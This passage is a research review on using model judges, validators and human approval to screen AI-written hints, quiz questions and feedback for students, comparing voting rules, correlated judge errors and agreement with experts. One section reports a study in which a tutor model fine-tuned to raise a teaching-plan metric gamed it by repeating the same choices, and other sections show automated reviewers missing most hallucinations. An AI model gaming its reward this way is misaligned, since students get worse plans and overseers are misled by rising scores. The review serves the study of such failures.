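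The majority rule stops more faulty drafts than a single reviewer does and loses fewer sound ones. Rejecting a draft when any reviewer objects, rather than when a majority does, stops about 10 more faulty drafts but loses about 122 more sound ones, or roughly 13 good hints for every bad one. That may be justified when a hint could endanger a child, but it is not justified for clumsy wording unless the fallback is nearly as good as the hint.

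"Unanimity" is an ambiguous name for these rules, because requiring every reviewer to approve a draft is the same as letting any one of them reject it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls rejection on any objection "pessimistic" voting, and rejection only when every judgment is negative "optimistic" voting. It applied both rules to 16 judgments of each mathematical proof. If each judgment independently passes 95% of sound work, pessimistic voting passes only 44% of it. The experiment therefore limited how much sound work a rule could reject, and counted any rule that exceeded the limit as passing everything.

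*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the expected trade-off in real verdicts from three inexpensive model judges on 1,000 solutions. When all three had to approve, 85.5% of accepted proofs were correct, compared with 74.4% under a majority vote. But the unanimous rule accepted only 77.7% of the correct proofs, while the majority vote accepted 91.2%. When only two judges voted and both had to approve, the stricter judge largely determined the result.

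A majority vote helps only if each reviewer catches more than half of the faults. If three independent reviewers each catch 25%, a majority vote catches just 16%, while the "any" rule catches 58%. Catch rates can be this low for teaching material. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found about 7.5% of those comments invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones, and a majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid ones.

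The researchers then let any four of the 14 judges veto a comment. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments and rejected 4.5% of valid ones. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of invalid comments on its own but rejected 16.2% of valid ones. The researchers needed expert labels to find that four was the best number, so a developer cannot simply copy it. All of these models are now old, and a developer would have to measure the rates again for current ones.

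Jain and colleagues also found that 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. A missing verdict acts as an objection under a rule that counts approvals, and as an approval under a rule that counts objections. The developers were using the votes to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid. Under the majority rule, their largest error was 14.8 percentage points, which fell to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. The missing verdicts had almost no effect on the veto. In a live tutor, however, a veto that ignores missing verdicts would release a draft if every reviewer crashed, so it needs a separate rule for that case, such as Kadir's default of showing the fallback.

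### What another vote is worth

The table for three reviewers depends on their errors being independent, but language models tend to make the same errors. Suppose that two reviewers copy the third's verdict on 39% of drafts, and that all three judge the rest independently. Each reviewer still catches 80% of faults and passes 95% of sound drafts.

| The system rejects a draft if | Caught, independent errors | Caught, shared errors | Sound passed, independent errors | Sound passed, shared errors |
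|---|---|---|---|---|
| any reviewer objects | 99.2% | 91.7% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| at least two object | 89.6% | 85.9% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| all three object | 51.2% | 62.4% | 99.99% | 98.0% |

All the results move towards those of a single reviewer. Under the "any" rule, the share of faults that escape rises about tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.3%.

The 39% comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes:

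effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Three judges with the same correlation are worth 1.7 votes, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.391, about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On another set of sentences, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, because the weaker judges outvoted it. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of pairs. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Answers counted as wrong if they differed from the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some shared errors may be defensible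 readings of ambiguous sentences.

Judges from one model family can be worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, three such judges are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.3 independent votes. For judges of sentiment and toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge reduced bias the most and that judges beyond the third added little. Groups of judges that differed in both model and other settings did better than groups that differed only in model.

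A developer who can afford three model reviewers may therefore do better with one strong reviewer and a different kind of check, such as searching the hint for the answer.

### Trying a hint on simulated students

Another way to get a different kind of verdict is to have a model use the hint and see whether it helps. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* did this in 2023 with GPT-4 as the tutor and GPT-3.5 as the student. For each faulty program, GPT-4 wrote a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint. GPT-3.5 then tried to repair the program ten times without help and ten times with the explanation, and ordinary tests determined which repairs worked. If n₁ repairs worked without the explanation and n₂ with it, the student got the hint only if

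n₂ ≥ n₁, and either n₂ ≥ 5 or n₂ ≥ n₁ + 2.5

For a program meant to test whether a word reads the same backwards, the explanation raised the number of working repairs from two to six, and the hint passed. In another case, GPT-4 misdiagnosed a program three times in a row. In those three rounds, ten attempts without the explanation produced eight, six and five working repairs, while attempts with it produced none, so all three hints failed.

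The researchers tested the method on three sets of programs, 79 in all. Each cell gives the share of released hints that human tutors rated as good, followed by the share of programs for which the system released a hint.

| Version | Basic algorithms | Text patterns | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated students | 82.0% / 100% | 91.7% / 100% | 93.3% / 100% |
| One try at a hint | 91.7% / 48.0% | 96.4% / 58.3% | 94.4% / 60.0% |
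| Up to three tries | 94.7% / 76.0% | 97.6% / 87.5% | 95.5% / 73.3% |
| Up to three tries, GPT-4 as the student | 84.8% / 92.0% | 93.5% / 95.8% | 93.1% / 96.7% |

GPT-4 made a worse test student because it could often repair the program even when the explanation was wrong. If a student model can succeed without the hint, its success is weak evidence that the hint is good.

Retries greatly increased the number of students who got a hint, without lowering quality, as one would expect if the generator's failures are mostly random. But if the generator cannot solve a problem at all, each retry is another chance for a faulty draft to pass review. A reviewer that catches 80% of faulty drafts would have a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

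The benefit was also uneven. On data analysis, the check reduced bad hints from two to one, but good hints fell from 28 to 21. It was more worthwhile on basic algorithms, where GPT-4 made more mistakes.

The simulated students read the full explanation, while the real student would see only the short hint. Results were generally worse when the researchers tested the hint itself. The method therefore checks the diagnosis, and a tutor would still need a separate check for answer leakage, since an explanation that gives the complete repair is likely to pass this test easily.

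Asking a model whether students would find a hint helpful would be simpler, but the answer is unreliable. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2026) compared six models' predictions with the ratings 321 Japanese high-school students gave to feedback on their biology answers. The researchers measured how well the predicted and actual ratings agreed in rank order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For individual students, many of the models scored only about 0.1, and the best result was 0.479, from a model that had seen six other ratings by the same student. The models predicted group averages better, with GPT-5 scoring 0.638 without any information about the students. The models tended to overrate feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols, the qualities most likely to put off a struggling student.

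### Turning comments into a revision

A majority vote makes no sense when reviewers check for different things, as they often do. A word problem that is solvable, readable and interesting but contains an impossible quantity would pass by three votes to one. A draft therefore has to pass every check, but each check can wrongly reject sound drafts, and these errors add up. If four independent checks each pass 95% of sound drafts, only 81% of sound drafts pass all four. Discarding every rejected draft would waste the rest, which is a good reason to use the reviewers' comments to repair rejected drafts instead.

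The most detailed comparison of ways to do this comes from Ikram, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*. They took 600 problems from ASSISTments, an online homework platform, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite each one around one of 20 topics that interest students, such as basketball or TikTok. Four validators then gave a pass or fail with a short comment:

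- solvability: whether the problem still works and matches the original mathematics;
- realism: whether its quantities and details are plausible;
- readability: whether the language is about as hard as the original;
- authenticity: whether middle-school students could relate to it.

One original problem gave the distance from the tip of a pizza slice to the crust as 7 inches and asked about the circle. The first rewrite changed the setting to the centre circle of a basketball court, with 7 inches from the centre to the painted line. A validator rejected it because the circle would be far too small. The revision changed inches to feet, which kept the number and the mathematics, and it passed. However, in a plan for the same problem, the system recommended a radius of about 6 feet.

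The researchers compared three ways of turning comments into revisions, with up to three rounds each. In the centralised version, the system combined all the comments from failed checks and made one revision. In the planned version, a planning step first turned the comments into an ordered list of edits, with mathematical correctness first. In the decentralised version, each validator had its own reviser, and the system handled the criteria one at a time, in the order solvability, realism, authenticity, readability.

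Realism and authenticity failures were the most common in the first drafts, and solvability failures were rare. Most of the improvement came in the first round under all three methods. After that, the best method depended on the criterion. The decentralised version reduced realism and readability failures faster, while the planned version reduced authenticity failures fastest and had the fewest of them after one round.

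Ikram and colleagues suggest that a wrong quantity or a long sentence needs only a local edit, which is easier when the revision doesn't also have to meet three other demands, whereas authenticity depends on the whole scenario. They also suspect that the decentralised version's readability step reversed some of its authenticity edits, because it came afterwards and could remove the details that made a problem relatable. Running those steps in the opposite order would test this. The decentralised version can also need four revisions per round, compared with one for the centralised version.

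Another example shows problems that all four validators can miss. The original problem was to multiply −7 by −1.1, and the topic was the band Led Zeppelin. In the centralised version, a fan wrote down the two numbers and multiplied them, which kept the mathematics but made little use of the topic. The decentralised version used the product as a change in score in a trivia game, with no sensible reason for the negative signs. In the planned version, a fan bought seven stickers at $1.10 each. This is the most natural of the three, but the student no longer practises multiplying negative numbers. A check that compares only the answers would still pass it, because the answer is 7.7 in both the original and the new problem.

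### Revisions marked by their own validators

The validators that guided the revisions also counted the failures afterwards. The falling counts therefore show that the revised problems passed more of the validators' checks, but not that teachers or students would find them better.

Some of the fall would occur even if the verdicts were random, because problems that pass all the checks leave the process and those that fail get another chance. A validator that rejected one draft in five at random would reject 120 of 600 problems at first, then 24 of the 120 revisions, then about 5 of the next 24. Most of the apparent gain would again come in the first round.

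The counts mean more when the validators agree well with people. Three people with college-level mathematics each judged the same 45 first drafts. The researchers left out solvability because so few drafts failed it. Fleiss' kappa extends the usual measure of agreement to more than two raters.

| Criterion | Agreement among the three people (Fleiss' kappa) | Validator's verdict matches the human majority | Kappa, validator and human majority |
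|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.310 | 66.7% | 0.322 |
| Authenticity | 0.023 | 51.1% | 0.133 |
| Readability | 0.095 | 80.0% | 0.281 |

The human raters agreed with one another on authenticity hardly more than chance, so the validator had no settled standard to meet. The planned version's lead on this criterion is therefore the least trustworthy result. The validator matched the majority on readability 80% of the time, largely because most problems passed, so its kappa was much lower.

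The human majority was not always right either. One draft had a baseball player throw 7.1 innings in one game and 3.4 in another. The validators failed it because innings are counted in thirds, but the human raters, who probably did not know the game well, passed it. A teacher who knows the class's interests would be a better judge of both realism and authenticity. All 45 drafts were also unrevised, so the study has no human judgment of whether revision improved the problems.

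### Critics and committees

Ikram and colleagues gave every validator a narrow job. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation by Karbasi (2026), compares two looser arrangements for writing middle-school mathematics questions. In the teacher-critic cycle, one model writes a question with its answer, another comments on its clarity, relevance and difficulty, and the first revises it, for two to five rounds. Collective consensus combines candidates, comments and votes in one conversation. Several models take turns, and each can write a new question, revise an existing one or endorse another model's. A final model, called the "CEO", then releases the agreed question or picks the best one if the models disagree.

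Karbasi also used another model to check whether the thinking a question required matched the requested difficulty, from recall for easy questions to evaluation and creation for hard ones. The system kept only strong matches. GPT-4 then scored the results from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how well the question matched the requested difficulty.

| Method | Difficulty match | Average of all five scores |
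|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no examples | 4.41 | 4.40 |
| One prompt with examples | 4.02 | 4.42 |
| Collective consensus, random selection | 3.94 | 4.34 |
| Teacher-critic cycle, random selection | 4.11 | 4.45 |
| Collective consensus, filtered | 4.96 | 4.65 |
| Teacher-critic cycle, filtered | 4.88 | 4.64 |

With the filter, consensus and the teacher-critic cycle scored practically the same, and both scored higher than a single prompt. Without it, consensus scored slightly below a single prompt with examples and the teacher-critic cycle slightly above, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing among finished questions rather than from discussion.

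Even that gain partly reflects how it was measured, because the filter selected for a match with the requested difficulty, which was also one of the five scores. The difficulty score accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the average for consensus and four-fifths for the teacher-critic cycle. Karbasi warns that many scores were close to the maximum, so small differences between good methods mean little, and that nobody compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings.

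Scores rose between two and three rounds of discussion and then levelled off or fell slightly. Consensus worked best with three models and worse with four. Karbasi did not apply the filter to questions from a single prompt. That design would need the least computation, and these results give no reason to think it would do worse.

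## Tests of automated reviewers against expert judgment

GPT-4 gave Karbasi's filtered questions high scores, but nobody checked whether teachers would have scored them the same way. To find out whether automated reviewers detect the faults an expert would, several teams have given both the same quiz questions, lessons or written feedback. They usually report how often the two agreed, which can be a poor measure of how many faulty drafts the automated reviewer would stop.

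### High agreement and missed faults

In CODE-GEN, the quiz system that Duan and colleagues described in April 2026, the Validator checks five criteria besides answer keys and distractors. The system starts from an instructor's learning objectives, sample questions and code. When a user picks a topic, the system finds the most relevant examples and passes them to the generator, which also writes an explanation of each option.

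Six teachers reviewed the 288 questions and clicked "Agree" or "Disagree" for each of the Validator's verdicts, producing 2,016 judgments. When they disagreed with a verdict, they explained why, writing 131 comments in all.

The counts below follow from the published percentages. In the last two rows, the split between right and wrong rejections is an estimate based on the agreement rates.

| Criterion | Faulty questions | Faults caught | Sound questions rejected | Agreement with experts | Agreement if everything had passed |
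|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wording | 6 | 0 | 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Valid and suitable code | 9 | 0 | 4 | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Match with the learning objective | 1 | 0 | 3 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Correct answer key | 12 | 8 | 11 | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Explanation of the right answer | 15 | 9 | 7 | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Wrong options (distractors) | about 53 | about 8 | about 5 | about 83% | about 82% |
| Explanations of the wrong options | about 37 | about 10 | about 3 | about 90% | about 87% |

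On four of the seven criteria, a reviewer that approved every question would have agreed with the experts at least as often as the Validator did. Agreement was high mainly because most of the questions were sound.

The Validator's weakness is clearest for distractors. It accepted poor distractors in 15.6% of the questions and rejected only 4.5% of the questions on this criterion. Even if every rejection was correct, it caught only 22% of the questions with poor distractors (4.5 / (15.6 + 4.5)). The table's estimate is about 15%, with a kappa of about 0.2.

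The Validator tended to accept text that was technically correct but did not address what beginners find difficult. The experts pointed out problems it had missed. One called the distractors in a question about Python lists "obviously wrong" and suggested better ones, based on students' habits of confusing an item's position with its value and miscounting positions by one. Another complained that the explanation of a loop did not mention why the loop runs again after printing "stop".

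The automated reviewer caught two-thirds of the wrong answer keys, but it also rejected 11 correct ones, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Once, it correctly calculated the answer as 2 but treated this as the second option, and so rejected a key that correctly marked the first option, whose value was 2. In other cases, its written analysis supported the question but its verdict was negative. A short program that compares the values would avoid the first kind of mistake.

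The Validator caught none of the nine code faults, which is surprising because it could run the code. One possible reason is that the criterion also covered whether the code demonstrated the right concept, which can't be determined by running it.

Even these catch rates may be too high, because the experts could see the Validator's verdict and agreeing with it took less effort than disagreeing. If both the Validator and the expert missed a fault, the question counted as a success.

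Each expert also judged a different set of questions, so the study could not measure how often they would have agreed with one another. The experts clicked "Agree" at similar rates, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign of similar standards, but a shared habit of clicking "Agree" would also produce similar rates.

### An evaluator that was too strict

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides lesson materials for schools in England, had the opposite problem with distractors. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated evaluator for Aila, Oak's AI lesson-planning assistant. The evaluator used GPT-4o to judge lessons on 24 criteria, including factual accuracy, cultural bias and Americanisms. It scored 19 criteria from 1 to 5 and marked the other five true or false.

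The evaluator scored 4,985 lessons. Users had made 2,249 of them with Aila, and Aila had produced the rest without user input. Oak used the scores to find weaknesses in Aila and compare versions of it, rather than to screen lessons before teachers saw them.

One of the lowest-scoring criteria was whether quiz answers were "minimally different", meaning the wrong answers were close enough to the right one to test understanding. Twenty qualified teachers working at Oak rated questions on the same scale. After the researchers excluded one teacher's unreliable ratings, 311 questions remained, each rated by one teacher.

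The evaluator gave a lower score than the teacher for 75% of the questions. One of them asked what type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The correct answer on file was a constitutional monarchy, and the distractors were a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. The teacher gave the distractors 4 out of 5, with a reservation about socialism. The evaluator gave them 2, because each was a fundamentally different political system.

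That was a fair reading of the evaluator's instructions, which asked for options that differed only slightly, but teachers wanted options a student might plausibly choose. They gave low scores when the correct answer was the only positive one, had a different grammatical form from the others, or repeated words from the question. They gave high scores when all the options belonged to the same category or reflected common misconceptions. Clark and colleagues added these points to the evaluator's prompt, with examples.

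| | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as the teacher | 19% | 27% |
| Lower score than the teacher | 75% | 62% |
| Higher score than the teacher | 6% | 11% |
| Mean squared error | 3.83 | 2.95 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Share of the teachers' 1s that the evaluator also scored 1 | 78% | 78% |
| Share of the evaluator's 1s that the teacher also scored 1 | 19% | 22% |

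Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The improvement was statistically significant, but a typical gap of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale remained. The gain may also be overstated, because the researchers took their guidance and examples from teachers' ratings and then measured the improvement on the same 311 questions.

Clark and colleagues consider strictness the safer error because it flags more potential problems. This is reasonable for finding weak spots in Aila, but in a release gate it would cause many false rejections. Even with the revised prompt, the teacher gave a higher score to nearly four in five of the questions that received the evaluator's lowest score. Oak planned to add an agent that would use the evaluator's feedback to improve lessons before display. With this evaluator, the agent would have rewritten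 many good questions.

GPT-4o is long out of date, so Oak's error rates are mostly of historical interest, but the contrast with CODE-GEN is still useful. Both teams asked language models to judge distractors, and one reviewer accepted nearly everything while the other marked most questions too low. Developers can't assume that a model judge will err in a particular direction.

### Sixteen criteria for feedback

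Rewriting the prompt helped Oak's evaluator somewhat. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, compared prompting with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. DeanLLM is a reviewer for AI-written feedback on students' assignments, intended to check each text before the student sees it. It has 16 criteria in three groups:

- Content quality, with scores from 0 to 2: alignment with the assignment's goals, specificity, motivating tone, strengths, weaknesses and clarity.
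- Educational effectiveness, with yes-or-no labels: whether the feedback explains the goal, responds to the current work or suggests a next step, and whether it addresses the task, the process, the student's management of their own learning, or the student as a person.
- Hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements, also with yes-or-no labels: whether the feedback contradicts the student's work or assignment, itself, or established facts.

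Three experts labelled 200 pieces of feedback on synthetic computer-science assignments. To protect students' privacy, the researchers had language models imitate real assignments and submissions, matching their length and quality. In one example, the feedback gave the number of animals inserted by a database script as 12, and later gave the total as 20. One expert marked the feedback as contradicting both the student's work and itself.

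The researchers prompted four models with the criteria, either alone or with examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the experts' scores, on labels with explanations, and on both.

| Reviewer | Overall accuracy | Overall kappa | Kappa: content quality | Kappa: educational effectiveness | Kappa: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, prompted with examples | 74.9% | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
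| o3-pro, prompted with examples | 74.3% | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on scores | 79.8% | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on explanations | 72.1% | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Average human coder | 78.3% | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Adding examples to the prompt made almost no difference on average. Fine-tuning on scores gave the best overall result, with 79.8% accuracy and a kappa of 0.686, slightly above the average human coder. But the coders' figures come from a separate calibration set, and the coders did far better than the model on hallucinations.

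It may seem odd that the overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any of the three groups. This can happen because some labels are much more common on one criterion than on another. Suppose that 90% of feedback is clear and 10% contains a false statement. A reviewer that marks every text as clear and free of false statements is right 90% of the time on each criterion, and its kappa on each is 0. If the two criteria are combined, half of all the labels are "yes", so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is

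(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

A reviewer can raise its overall kappa by knowing which labels are usual, even if it can't tell good feedback from bad. The prompted models had an overall kappa of about 0.6, but their kappa for content quality was close to 0. The model fine-tuned on explanations got 67.5% of the content labels right, compared with the human coders' average of 65.9%, but its kappa on those labels was exactly 0. It would have got the same scores by giving every text the same mark.

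### How many false statements got through

Qian and colleagues set out to assess how often DeanLLM misses faults, but they report only accuracy, kappa and F1. For the yes-or-no hallucination labels, these three figures are enough to calculate the share of hallucinations DeanLLM caught. The figures are consistent with a test set of 300 labels, 62 of which marked a hallucination.

| Reviewer | Hallucinations caught (of 62) | False alarms (of 238) | Accuracy |
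|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted without examples | 5 (8%) | 1 (0.4%) | 80.7% |
| o3-pro, prompted with examples | 20 (32%) | 0 | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on scores | 25 (40%) | 19 (8%) | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on explanations | 46 (74%) | 94 (39%) | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on both | 57 (92%) | 143 (60%) | 50.7% |

A reviewer that never flagged anything would have been right on 79.3% of these labels. The reviewer with the best overall agreement was only slightly more accurate than that, and missed 60% of the hallucinations. The o3 models may have had an advantage, because the coders could see o3's hallucination labels while they worked.

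Qian and colleagues say that fine-tuning on explanations sharply reduced performance, and suggest that the explained examples were too few or made the task too complicated. For hallucinations, though, the change looks more like a shift in strictness. The last four reviewers in the table all have catch rates 32 to 35 percentage points above their false-alarm rates. The stricter ones could be a reasonable choice where false statements are dangerous and another draft is easy to produce.

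In the proposed system, the tutor writes several versions of the feedback, and DeanLLM scores them. The system then releases the strongest version, or asks for another if none meets the safety threshold. A single hallucination of any kind makes a text fail on safety. Educational effectiveness has its own score:

score = 100 × (0.4 × next step + 0.2 × task + 0.4 × process + 0.4 × self-regulation) / 1.4

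Each item is 1 if the feedback contains that kind of comment and 0 otherwise. "Self-regulation" means how students manage their own learning. Comments about the student as a person, such as "Great job!", do not count.

Qian and colleagues did not test this process with students or check whether it improved the released feedback. They used the fine-tuned reviewer to compare ten AI tutors on 2,000 pieces of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.5 out of 100 for safety, meaning the reviewer flagged one of its 200 texts. Because the reviewer misses more than half of hallucinations, the other 199 may still contain some.

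### Separate marks and overall impressions

The experts' marks on different criteria tended to rise and fall together, but DeanLLM's hardly did. Qian and colleagues conclude that people judge feedback as a whole, while the model applies each criterion mechanically. They link the experts' pattern to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises a person's marks for others.

Mechanical marking can be useful in a release check, where a friendly tone should not make a reviewer more lenient about a false statement. But feedback can include a strength, a weakness and a next step and still be useless because the next step is unrelated to the weakness. An expert who reads the whole text is more likely to notice this.

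The evidence for the difference is weaker than it looks. The experts' marks came from 200 texts, and the model's came from the 2,000 texts by the ten tutors. The model also gave those tutors average scores between 91 and 99 out of 100 for content quality. If almost every text gets full marks, the scores vary little, so low correlations between criteria are likely. A fair comparison would have people and the model mark the same texts, including many poor ones.

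### Choosing the best essay feedback

A reviewer that can't reliably tell whether a draft is good enough may still be able to choose the better of two. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, tested this on feedback for student essays. For each aspect of an essay, such as word choice, GPT-5.1 wrote eight drafts. Three small models scored them, each on one criterion, and the system kept the draft with the highest average:

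- Specificity measures how much of the feedback refers to the essay and how much of the essay it covers.
- Helpfulness measures whether the feedback suggests changes that the student could make.
- Validity measures whether the feedback fits the marking guide's description of the essay's score.

The researchers trained each evaluator on its own set of 14,000 to 99,000 examples, depending on the criterion. They then measured how often it chose the same draft from a pair as three educational experts did. Random choices would match the experts' about half the time.

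| Reviewer | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, best prompt | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 78.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Small Llama model, before training | 40.4% | 26.2% | 51.3% |
| Small Llama model, after training | 82.0% | 86.4% | 83.5% |

The trained evaluators had kappas of 0.52 for specificity, 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.59 for validity. They did better than much larger models that had only a prompt, as DeanLLM's fine-tuned reviewer did on overall agreement. Newer models have since overtaken both large models.

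Experts also rated the highest- or lowest-scoring feedback on 300 essays. On a five-point scale, the high-scoring feedback averaged 4.67 for usefulness in revision, against 1.30 for the low-scoring feedback. The gaps were smaller for faithfulness to the essay (3.62 against 1.53) and for matching the marking guide (3.02 against 2.05). When a small language model, rather than students, revised the essays, the experts preferred the version based on high-scoring feedback 70.3% of the time.

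These results probably overstate what a school would gain. They compare the best of eight drafts with the worst, but the realistic alternative is to release a single draft. The pairs in the agreement test also came from three different prompts, some of which left out the essay's score or the marking guide. Drafts like these are probably easier to tell apart than eight drafts from the same prompt.

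The validity evaluator has a more basic limitation because it reads only the feedback and the description of the essay's score, not the essay. People had already scored the essays in the experiments, but if a score were wrong in a live system, the evaluator would favour feedback that matched it.

Choosing the best draft also means the system always releases something, even if all eight drafts are poor. The average score of 3.02 for match with the marking guide suggests that the chosen draft is often only adequate. The system still needs a minimum standard and a fallback for when no draft meets it.

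### Training a tutor to raise its score

A reviewer's scores may help to choose good drafts but still be a poor target for training the generator. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) reports that training a generator to score higher produced worse teaching plans.

They gave a tutor based on Gemini 3.1 Pro 2,000 short descriptions of learners and asked for a plan of five activities for each. For every activity, the tutor made five decisions: how complex the content should be, what thinking the task should require, how much support to give, how the learner should take part, and how to approach the subject. Each decision had four options. Tables based on learning theory gave every option a score from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner, and the metric was the average over the whole plan:

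plan score = (sum of the scores of all 25 choices) / 25

The metric uses the same description of the learner throughout the plan, so it doesn't account for anything learned from earlier activities. The best choice for the first activity is therefore also the best for the fifth, and a plan that makes the same choices five times gets the highest possible score.

The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B to make the choices that the metric scored highest. Thirty-one graduate students with education degrees then rated the plans without knowing which had changed.

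| | Metric before | Metric after | Expert rating before (1–5) | Expert rating after (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lowest-scoring plans, replaced by the fine-tuned model's | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 highest-scoring plans, left unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The fine-tuned model repeated its choices through all five activities in every plan. It did the same for 200 learners who were not in the training data. For the thinking task, it chose repeated practice for all 200. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall metric still rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because scores for the other four decisions improved.

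Between 19% and 25% of criticisms of the new plans mentioned the repeated choices, depending on who classified the comments. Plans that drew this criticism averaged a rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the others. But the repetition may not explain the whole fall in ratings, because the fine-tuned model also copied stock descriptions from its training data, so the new plans hardly mentioned the individual learner.

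Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity", meaning that a metric may describe existing plans accurately and still be a bad target for training. The argument about repetition supports this, but the experiment does not clearly show that the metric was accurate. Before the training, its scores had no clear relation to the experts' ratings, and the experts rated the lowest- and highest-scoring plans about the same. Since 90% of the ratings were 4 or 5, they may have varied too little to show a difference.

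Repairing the scoring was not simple either. When the researchers changed it so that the learner advanced during the plan, the new plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse.

DeanLLM's effectiveness score has a similar weakness. A text can get full marks by including one comment of each required kind, however poor the comments are. In one annotated example, the words "Consider adding" alone counted as feedback on self-regulation. A tutor trained on this score might learn to insert such phrases everywhere. FeedEval's specificity score could also encourage feedback that quotes the essay at length but explains little.

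Choosing the best of several drafts puts less pressure on a metric than training does, because the generator stays the same. But a developer who keeps editing a prompt until the reviewer's scores go up is also optimising for that reviewer. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend working out what a perfect score would look like before training on a metric, and reporting measures that are not part of the score, such as how often the tutor repeats itself.

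### Which judgments to leave to people

Automated reviewers do best on narrow questions with a clear reference. A model that can run code is useful for checking an answer key, and prompted models recognised kinds of feedback, such as a suggested next step, about as consistently as human coders did. Trained evaluators can also compare drafts of essay feedback reasonably well. Ordinary code can check some of Oak's criteria without a language model, such as whether a correct answer repeats words from the question.

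People still need to judge whether a distractor would tempt a beginner, whether an explanation addresses the student's difficulty, and whether a series of activities makes sense as a whole. They should also check for false statements about a student's work, because the automated reviewers in DeanLLM's test either missed most of them or raised many false alarms. People should check for subtle answer leakage too, because Kadir's panel of models missed most of the leaks that human raters saw.

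Human judgment is not always a reliable standard. In the study by Ikram and colleagues, the human raters hardly agreed on whether a problem was authentic, so the automated validator had little chance of matching them. For criteria like this, teachers first need to agree on what they are looking for. Oak's analysis of the reasons behind its teachers' scores is a good example to follow, provided that the developers test the resulting prompt on new questions.

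Experts with limited time should check some of the drafts that the reviewer passed as well as those it rejected. Otherwise, they will never see its false passes. In CODE-GEN, 45 of the 275 questions that passed the check on distractors had poor distractors. At that rate, a random sample of 20 passed questions would have a 97% chance of including at least one with poor distractors. Wrong answer keys were rarer, with 4 in 269 passed questions, so an expert would need to check about 200 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

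## Trials in which experts approve each message

Automated reviewers miss many subtle faults, so some platforms have a qualified person read every draft before the student sees it. Google's LearnLM team ran the fullest school trial of this arrangement from 13 May to 30 June 2025 with Eedi, a British company that runs an online mathematics platform. Students did well with the messages that tutors approved, but the trial did not measure how much the approval contributed to their results.

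### How the LearnLM trial worked

In the trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools used Eedi for an hour a week. They worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option matches a common misconception, so the platform can infer the likely cause of a mistake from the option a student picks.

Students received help when they got the first question in a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to static hints, which were prepared messages about the misconception, and 74 to live tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs, and the student's screen looked the same in either case.

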